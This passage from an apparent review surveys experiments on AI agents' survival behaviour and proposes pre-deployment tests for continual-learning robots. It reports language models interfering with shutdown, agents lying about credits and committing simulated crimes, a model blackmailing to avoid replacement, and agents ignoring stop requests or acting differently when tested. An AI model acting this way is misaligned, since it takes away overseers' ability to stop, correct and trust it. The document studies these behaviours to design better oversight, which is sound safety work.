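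None of these reports describes an agent trying to gain resources or stay switched on, but the agents had little reason to, since nothing threatened them and they had few resources to compete for. Other researchers have added scarcity and the possibility of death to agents' environments.

### Five towns and a rising crime count

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 places and over 120 tools, including ones for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. The rules forbade violence, theft, arson and deception. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it reached zero or if the others voted to remove them. In four of the towns, all the agents ran on the same model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town had a mix of the four models.

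The table gives the number of survivors and the deceptions that Akkil and colleagues could confirm from the town's records. Some crime totals come from press reports: Fortune (2026) for Grok, Gizmodo for Gemini, and Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) for GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5 |
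| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, all dead within four days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | None, all dead within seven days | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of the four | 3 of 10 | 237 | 12 |

Huxiu reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the per-agent counts that Akkil and colleagues published add up to 237. The full report defines a crime as a punch, theft or act of arson that succeeded, though Gizmodo objected that the experiment did not seem to define one.

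The results don't support the suggestion in Live Science's headline, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the agents broke the law to stay alive. All ten agents survived in both the town with the most crime and the town with none, while all ten died in a town with many crimes and in another with almost none. According to Huxiu, the GPT-5-mini agents starved because they kept discussing plans for cooperation and never earned the credits they needed.

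The "self-destruction" refers to Mira, an agent in the mixed town. Huxiu reports that Mira and another agent running on Gemini formed an alliance, burned down public buildings and then fell out. Mira then reportedly cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which was the opposite of self-preservation, whatever its reason.

The deceptions are better evidence of survival behaviour. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, although the town's records showed that it still had some. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. However, the Grok town lasted less than four days, and both towns had roughly one confirmed deception a day. The Claude cases were also the easiest to check.

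Akkil and colleagues also argue that agents adopt the habits of those around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04%. The drop for Grok is large, but it comes from three agents in a single run, and agents on the same model varied widely. In the mixed town, one Gemini agent broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and another in only 0.6%. Akkil and colleagues say that the broad outcomes were similar in repeated runs, but they report figures from one run per town. They do not claim to rank the models, which were cheaper versions rather than each company's best.

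The instructions complicate the experiment further. They included a warning in capital letters that an agent would die at zero energy, and they gave every agent the ultimate goal of living, exploring and thriving. Each agent also had to maintain its "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, though they also stated that violence was criminal. One role called for physical confrontations and another for taking whatever the agent could. The agents had no single task, but they had a goal of survival and a hint that violence could help them. The hint can't fully explain the violence, because the Claude agents received the same text and punched nobody.

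### Hunger and poison

In 2025, before the OpenLife trial, Masumori and Ikegami tested language-model agents in a simpler simulated world without telling them to survive (*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*). The agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other. When food was plentiful, agents often shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, agents on the strongest models attacked others in more than 80% of cases.

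In a second test, the agents had instructions to fetch a treasure. Compliance fell from 100% to 33% when the route crossed a lethal poison zone. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models habits that favour survival.

The poison test is the more interesting of the two because survival conflicted with an instruction. But it can't show whether the agent treated survival as a goal in itself or as a means to complete the task. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also turn back, because it couldn't retrieve the treasure if it died on the way. The researchers could have distinguished these motives with a task the agent could complete but not survive, for example by letting it throw the treasure out of the poison before its energy ran out.

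### How often models interfere with shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown tests on language models. In the tests, published in 2025, a model working through simple maths problems learned partway that its computer would shut down before it finished. The researchers counted how often the model interfered with the shutdown.

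The results depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the instructions didn't mention allowing it, and in 7 of 100 when they included an instruction to allow shutdown. With that instruction, codex-mini interfered in 12 of 100 runs and o4-mini in 1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet interfered in 3 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.

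Palisade later extended the tests to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*). Some models interfered with shutdown in as many as 97% of trials in one condition, despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were more likely to resist when told they would never run again. Surprisingly, they obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their most authoritative instructions.

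Most of the models in these tests have since been replaced, so the figures are a poor guide to how often today's models would interfere. They are more useful for showing how much a few words can change the rate.

### A drive, confusion or a role

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the early results showed confusion about instructions. The model was told to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, but not which mattered more. In the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting, they found it trying to reconcile the two instructions. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering with shutdown altogether.

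This explains the fall from 79 to 7 for o3 very well, but not why a model would interfere in 97% of trials after an explicit instruction not to. Palisade's researchers suggest another cause, that training models with external reward for solving problems may also reward them for getting around obstacles. On that account, the model resists shutdown so it can finish its task. All of these tests included unfinished work, so none shows that a model would resist shutdown with nothing left to do.

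Another objection is that the models are playing a role. A language model learns to continue text, and in many stories an AI that faces shutdown fights back. If a prompt resembles such a story, the model may write the action that fits. The essayist Amanda Gefter argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Her first example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of GPT-4 hiring a person online and lying to them to get past a CAPTCHA. She compares his account with transcripts of the experiment and calls it "wildly misleading".

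Several results fit the objection that the models are role-playing. Models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. The OpenLife agents became more active after their instructions began to describe them as artificial life, although other changes may have contributed. In the simulated towns, the instructions specified most of the role in advance.

One result in *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, fits less well with the explanation that models misbehave only because they recognise a fictional scene. Claude Opus 4 acted as a company's email agent that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Under that explanation, one would expect the reverse. The comparison isn't conclusive, because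 the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed. A model that suspects a test may also behave well because it expects to be observed.

The three explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions should fix confusion, and a less dramatic description should reduce role-play, but neither would be enough if training had produced a lasting preference for staying switched on. The possibility of role-play is a good reason not to infer a will to survive from a single transcript. It is a much weaker reason to think the agent is safe, because an agent with real tools does the same damage whether it wants to survive or is imitating a character who does.

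### What carries over to agents with intrinsic reward

A language model's rate of shutdown resistance, whether 7% or 97%, is not evidence of how likely a curious or homeostatic robot is to resist shutdown. Such a robot may have no language, in which case it could not misread an instruction or imitate a character from a story, and telling it to allow shutdown would do nothing.

In these studies, agents that compute no intrinsic reward explored an island, hoarded credits and turned back from poison, so such behavior doesn't show that an agent has a drive for novelty, internal balance or survival. An observer could also miss a drive that is present, because an agent trained on intrinsic reward might sit idle in a test that offers nothing new. The language models also fell into idle loops, but for other reasons.

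The evidence becomes more relevant if developers give a language model an intrinsic reward and let its weights keep changing. The model would start with the behaviors these studies describe, and training would strengthen whichever ones earned the most reward. When an Eko agent read the source code of its world, its weights did not change, and the researchers could prevent a repeat by sealing the environment. For an agent rewarded for better predictions, that source code would be one of the most rewarding things it could find, because it contains the rules for everything else in the environment. Learning would make the agent more likely to look for such files in the next environment.

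## How to test such agents before deployment

A test before release could show whether an agent searches for its own source code, blocks its off switch or takes control away from people. Most tests of this kind compare what an agent took with what its assigned task required, which is impossible for an agent that has no assigned task.

### Measuring control without a task

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what an assigned task needs. Its agents look after a simulated Linux computer. One task is to create an account that can only read log files. An agent that also gives itself unrestricted administrator rights has taken more than the task needs.

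A robot that learns from curiosity alone has no such minimum. If the tester sets it at zero, opening any door counts as power-seeking, but without a minimum, no action counts as power-seeking.

When an agent has no assigned task, testers can partly rely on a list of permissions instead. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats curiosity in language models as a warning sign when it leads them beyond the assigned task or the authorised scope. An owner can allow an agent into the hall, kitchen and study without giving it a task there. But such a list covers only what somebody thought of, so testers should also measure the effects of the agent's behaviour.

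| What to measure | How | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own empowerment | Estimate how much information its actions carry into its later observations | Influence over what people believe |
| Other people's loss of empowerment | Compare their empowerment around the trained agent with their empowerment around a comparison agent | Harm that leaves their choices open |
| Resources held | Track the energy, money, tools and access it holds over time | Anything the tester didn't think to count |
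| Irreversible changes | Check what nobody could restore afterwards | Damage that someone can repair at great cost |
| The price of avoiding a stop | Count the steps, energy or reward it gives up | Avoidance that costs nothing |

These figures still need a baseline. The obvious one is a copy of the agent that learns for the same time in the same flat with its intrinsic reward switched off. This copy will wander and may break things or free a trapped person by accident, a weakness it shares with the random assistant that Yang and colleagues used as their baseline. A robot that stays parked should therefore be a second baseline.

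Irreversible changes are hard to count, because a tester would have to list everything in the flat that matters. Turner's attainable utility preservation avoids the list by penalising an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of unrelated tasks. In his experiments, agents became more careful even when these tasks were randomly generated. He designed the penalty to accompany a task reward, but a tester can also use it as a measurement. Suppose the robot has a 0.9 chance of reaching the bedroom, 0.8 of dimming a lamp and 0.9 of bringing a cup to the kitchen. If it smashes the only cup, the last figure falls to 0, and the average change is 0.3. Gains count as well as losses, so the score would also rise if the robot picked up a master key.

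### Small worlds and text games

In the best-known off-switch test, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One square on the direct route has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the run ends at 100 steps. A button off the route disables this square. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) puts the direct route at eight steps and the route via the button at twelve, so an agent that reaches the goal scores 42 or 38. But half of the direct runs end at −100, so that route averages −29. An agent that maximises its reward should therefore press the button every time.

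The suite also has a safety score that the agent never sees, and in this world it counts only runs without an interruption. Pressing the button therefore lowers the score by only 4 points out of 42, so average scores would barely differ between an agent that allows the interruption and one that disables it. Counting button presses shows the difference directly and works equally well for an agent with no goal to reach.

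Tests should cover the learning period. In another of the 2017 worlds, both programs tested learned to cross an island without touching the water, but they entered the water more than 100 times while learning, which a test of the finished programs would have missed.

A good score can also come from a misunderstanding. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the grids to language models as text without explaining the symbols. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an almost perfect safety score in the off-switch world because it mistook the freezing square, marked I, for something to collect. It walked onto the square, froze, and concluded that it had picked up the item. The result doesn't show how the model would treat a switch it understood.

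MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, uses text-based games instead of grids. Its measure of power, explained in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), adds up an agent's physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and effect on social status over a game. The agents in these games usually play for points, but the total doesn't depend on the points, so a tester could also apply it to an agent that ignores them. However, adding money to status requires someone to decide how much of one equals how much of the other, and some labels are odd. In an example from *Just Ask Jev* (2026), the benchmark flags taking an afternoon nap rather than pretending to be a rich guest on a list.

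Small tests can also give unstable scores. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 test of similar behaviour, has only 31 items. When *Just Ask Jev* used it to test an automatic detector, changing a single label moved the detector's score by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Estimating empowerment from an agent's record

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, work out an agent's control from a record of what it observed and did. The calculation uses no goals or rewards, which makes it one of the few tools that suit an agent without a task, although all the agents they tested did have tasks. Their measure, effective empowerment, is

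E = average of log₂ [ P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state) ]

The average covers the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there. The later state is a random number of steps ahead. Like the inverse-model reward, this measure counts only the control an agent uses, so a robot that always goes north from the hall scores 0.

A robot that collected keys and left them in a drawer would look harmless on this measure, so a tester should also calculate the maximum over all possible choices.

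Counting states doesn't work for language-model agents, because the same situation can be worded in many ways. Song and colleagues instead turn each piece of text into a list of numbers. They train neural networks to score how well a later observation fits what came before, once with the action included and once without it. The difference between the two scores gives the estimate. In grids and puzzles where they could also calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in a similar order to the true values, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

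Their most relevant result for safety comes from a simulated shop website where agents had to find login details on a hidden page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. The negative value is an estimation error, since true mutual information can't be negative. Nobody had labelled logging in as important, so a tester could use the method to find the moments when an agent gains access to something without listing them in advance.

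The estimator also fails in informative ways. In one set of tasks, a Qwen model left the sealed test site for outside websites in 41% of its runs. Its estimated empowerment stayed high even though it did badly at the tasks. Song and colleagues regard this as a distortion because they want the measure to predict success, but it would be a useful warning for a safety tester. In another setting, small models made invalid tool calls and got varied error messages, which the estimator counted as control. A high estimate therefore doesn't prove that the agent has gained power, but it is a reason to read the record.

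If the tested agent is rewarded for empowerment, a high empowerment score mostly confirms that its training worked. Measuring how much control people lose is then more informative.

### Newer tests and what they assume

Any test that reports few failures needs a check that it can detect them. Azarm and colleagues tested seven language models on a total of 2,800 tasks and found low rates of power-seeking, from 0 to 5.6% depending on the model. An AI judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers also explicitly told one model to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged every run.

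*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a request to stop into recorded coding sessions. The agent can check a digital signature to verify the request. In 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on that set was 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%.

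Two of their findings also apply to robots. In the runs without a signature check, 77% of the responses that disobeyed the request contained no refusal or plea for more time. The agents just kept working, so testers should record what an agent does as well as what it says. The researchers also planted false stop requests in the agents' data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Tests should therefore include some false signals, because a stranger can easily disable a machine that stops for anyone.

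All these stop requests interrupt a task. PowerSeeking Bench, introduced in *SafeMCP* (2026), depends even more on tasks. It gives an agent obstacles, such as a denied permission, so that the agent must either fail its task or take more power. An agent without a task has nothing to fail at, so it doesn't face that choice.

Huang and colleagues combine 29 evaluation tasks into a single score. They rate a model's unwanted motives, its ability to cause harm and its ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three ratings, so a low value for any of them keeps the score low. Across 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models caused harm undetected in simulated scenarios, but only 0.57 for individual scenarios. Multiplying is sensible for assessing a model at one point in time, but a continual learner that is harmless only because it lacks a skill may acquire that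 skill later, so testers should look at each rating separately.

Disempower-Grid is the closest of these tools to a test built for agents without external reward. Yang and colleagues used this set of small worlds to measure harm to bystanders, and they trained one of their assistants only on a person's empowerment, with no task score. Testers could use the same worlds for agents that pursue their own empowerment or are driven by curiosity or homeostasis.

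### A shutdown test in full

Existing shutdown tests are poor at identifying an agent's motives. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation in language models and concludes that they can't yet distinguish a strategy for reaching a goal from a simpler pattern that the scenario triggers. A curious robot's behavior could have a third explanation, since it may pull a lever just to see what happens. The test proposed here, which uses invented numbers, separates these explanations.

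The robot starts in the bedroom of a simulated flat and earns most of its intrinsic reward in the study. On the direct route, a stop signal ends the run half the time. A lever in an alcove off the route disconnects the signal. An identical alcove, equally far away, contains a dummy lever that looks and sounds just as unfamiliar but leaves the signal connected. Both levers light a lamp so that each has a lasting effect the robot can see. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for empowerment might prefer the working lever only because it controls more.

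1. Train several robots with the intrinsic reward on and several with it fixed at zero. Train another group with a reward of 1 for every step they keep running. If the test doesn't catch this last group, it can't detect avoidance.
2. Let all of them learn what the levers do. They must go through many stops, each followed by a new run, with the levers in every position. Then check what each robot's world model predicts. It should put the chance of a stop near 50% with the signal connected and near 0 with it disconnected.
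3. Freeze a copy of each robot and count how often it pulls each lever over several hundred runs.
4. Move both alcoves further from the route, a few steps at a time, and count again.
5. Repeat everything with different rules for how the end of a run enters learning.

Suppose the trained robot pulls the working lever in 40% of runs and the dummy in 15%, while the robot without a reward pulls each in 10%. The robots then differ by 30 percentage points on the working lever. Curiosity about levers in general explains about 5 of those points (15 − 10), and the other 25 (40 − 15) come from what the working lever does.

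Moving the alcoves shows how long a detour the robot will take to avoid a stop. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step in the study, with a discount factor of 0.9, so arriving there is worth 10. If a stop is worth 0, the direct route is worth 5 on average. A detour of d extra steps that guarantees arrival is worth 10 × 0.9^d, which is 5.3 for six steps and 4.8 for seven. A robot that avoids the stop only to protect its reward should accept a detour of up to six steps.

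This limit depends on what the learning program does when a run ends. The program can count everything after the stop as zero. It can also stop learning when someone presses the button, but *Enter the Matrix* (2017) warns that the agent may still collect less reward if this amounts to ending the run. The paper instead proposes hiding the interruption by switching the agent to a simulation, where it keeps receiving observations and reward as if nobody had stopped it. A curious robot might also benefit from being stopped if it restarts in a new place.

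| What follows a stop, as the robot learns it | Value of the direct route | Longest detour worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with a value of 0 | 5 | 6 steps |
| A restart in a familiar place worth 4 | 7 | 3 steps |
| A simulation that carries on as before | 10 | None |
| A restart in an unfamiliar place worth 12 | 11 | None, and the robot gains from being stopped |

Small programming details can matter just as much. In the 2017 off-switch experiment, the program that ignored interruptions did so only after the researchers changed it to record the move the interruption forced instead of the move the program had chosen.

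With all these variations, the tester can match the pattern of results to an explanation.

| Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The robot pulls both levers equally, more often than the robot without a reward, and loses interest as they become familiar | Curiosity about the switch |
| It prefers the working lever even when both are familiar, but stops once the end of a run costs it no reward | Avoidance of the stop, to protect its reward |
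| It still prefers the working lever when the end of a run costs it nothing | Survival as a goal, or a habit from earlier training |
| It pulls neither more often than the robot without a reward, and predicts correctly what they do | Neither curiosity nor avoidance |
| It pulls neither, and can't predict what they do | No result, because the robot must learn more first |

Further training under the new rule should gradually remove a habit, but it would not remove a survival goal that is part of the reward formula. A homeostatic robot may also try to get itself stopped, so the tester should count how often it goes out of its way to do so. The robot must be fully off after it is stopped. If it is only on standby and can wake itself, it could pass the test by "playing dead", the exception that Gunter and colleagues found to their stability result.

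Pulling the lever disconnects the robot's stop signal, so it is a safety problem even when the robot does it out of curiosity. The remedy depends on the motive. A supervised hour with the lever may be enough for a curious robot, but if the robot is protecting its reward, it needs a different rule for how runs end.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the robot goes through 300 runs without once disconnecting the signal. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is

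p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Ma and Wu (2026) use the formula behind this bound to test updates to simulated robots in *When Validation Stops Learning*. A 1% failure rate would still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 uses. A robot that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing the test, and would then fail about 10 times in 10,000 uses.

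Showing that a robot's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses. If a failure could injure someone, counting failure-free runs is not enough, and the robot also needs physical limits that don't depend on its behaviour.

The runs also have to be independent. In one part of the ShutdownMod experiment, four models complied in all 3,000 of their tests. If those tests were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be just under 0.1%. But they came from only 50 recorded coding sessions, each tested with six kinds of request at ten different points. In the worst case, where every test in a session gives the same result, there are only 50 independent observations and the bound rises to 5.8%. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by treating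 each session as a unit when they calculate their margins of error. Similarly, 300 runs of one trained robot are little evidence about another robot trained with different random numbers.

The calculation assumes a fixed policy, as Ma and Wu state, so it no longer applies once the robot has learned more. For example, the curious robot opened a kitchen drawer 92 times before turning to the medicine cabinet. After 90 harmless choices, the formula would have put the chance of opening the cabinet below 3.3%, but the robot was certain to open it three choices later. More observations of the same kind would not have helped, because each one changed the robot.

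Agents may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

### A staged procedure

A continual learner has to be tested on a schedule rather than once. Sheth and colleagues call for continuing oversight, and the stages below apply it to a household robot.

1. **Fix the terms.** Before testing, write down which version is under test, how much it may learn, what the testers will measure and what counts as failure. *DelegateEval* (2026) recommends this for software assistants that learn from experience, along with deliberately giving them some wrong feedback to see whether they absorb it. For a robot with no feedback from users, the equivalent is a faulty sensor.
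2. **Let copies learn in a sealed simulation.** Leave learning on, and run the copies for longer than the real robot will go between tests. Give each copy different random numbers and see how far they drift apart, as Ecoffet and colleagues suggested. Add new furniture, visitors and power cuts along the way.
3. **Test frozen copies at intervals.** Save a copy after each set amount of learning and put it through the shutdown test and the measures of control. Then repeat the tests on a spare copy with learning on, because the tests themselves teach the robot about its off switch. Delete the spare copy afterwards.
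4. **Release the robot with limits on its actions.** Cap its speed and force, lock the rooms it shouldn't enter, and keep its program, its reward formula and the stop circuit out of its reach.
5. **Re-test after further learning.** Show the current robot and its last tested copy the same recorded situations, and count how often they choose differently. Re-test when the count passes a set level, and also after a house move or a new appliance.
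6. **Stop under conditions set in advance.** These could include any interference with the stop signal, a measurable loss of control for the people in the flat, or a skill that no tested copy had.

The later stages are easier when most of the robot's control software stays fixed. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes designs in which developers freeze a tested controller and add a small module that adapts the robot's movements. Some of these designs also constrain new behaviour to stay close to the old. This approach limits how far the robot's behaviour can drift, but it also restricts what the robot can learn, and developers gave it an intrinsic drive so that it would learn.

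Developers could go further and hold back every update until it passes a test. Ma and Wu simulated this with a robot that learns ten pushing tasks one after another. Each check ran the old and new policies from the same starting positions and counted how often one succeeded and the other failed. In their example, confirming this way that an update leaves an old skill unchanged takes at least 117 pairs of runs, compared with 4,229 for a cruder method.

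The check let no harmful updates through, but it also blocked many good ones. With 2,000 test runs per update, the robot ended with a 60% success rate. A robot that accepted every update, and practised old examples to avoid forgetting, reached 100%. The simulated tasks were very simple and suited such practice, so the gap may not be the same size for real robots. The trade-off will probably remain, because a test strict enough to catch rare harm will also reject or delay some harmless changes. A robot that waits for approval also fails one of the conditions for continual learning, because it no longer updates itself while it acts.

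Repeated testing also makes a wrong pass more likely. Someone who runs a hundred tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe robot, can expect to be misled at some point. Ma and Wu divide the 5% among all future tests by allowing test number t an error probability of 0.05 × 6/(π²t²), which never adds up to more than 5%. With the 1% bound, the first test then requires about 350 clean runs, the tenth 810 and the hundredth 1,260.

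Whether an agent passes a safety test can also depend on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose a robot obeys the stop signal 30% of the time at first, 90% after safety training and 26% after a year of further learning. It might pass if compared with the original robot, because it has lost only 4 percentage points, even though it has lost 64 since safety training. Ma and Wu give the same figures for a robot's skill at a task, and recommend replacing the reference copy whenever a test confirms that a new version is at least as good.

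Averages across robots can hide similar losses. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) finds that agents which revise their own stored instructions can improve on average while a few get much worse. Testers should therefore report the worst robot's result as well as the average. The paper also finds that tests run at the time of an update agreed with later results on unseen cases only about 56% of the time.

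If a stop condition is met, the operator can restore the last copy that passed the tests. This undoes the learning since then but not the changes the robot made to the flat. The restored robot may still encounter moved furniture, open locks or a disconnected stop signal, and no test has covered how it behaves in those conditions.

### What current rules require

Governments have begun to require tests for dangerous behaviour. Huang and colleagues name the EU AI Act, California's SB-53 and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as frameworks that deal with measuring and reducing the risk of losing control of AI. These frameworks suit systems that developers release in finished versions better than agents that keep changing.

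The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system learns next. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. This exemption suits a machine that adjusts its grip within known limits. The maker of a curious robot can't list everything the robot will learn to do, but could document the limits on its actions and the schedule for re-testing.

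SB-53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes the small agents in most experiments on intrinsic motivation. If a larger system changed slightly every hour, it would be hard to say when it had become a substantially modified version.

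The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for reassessing a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning. The timing of tests for self-motivated agents should also depend on how much the agent has learned, but a robot that can change its habits within a hundred choices would need re-testing much more often.
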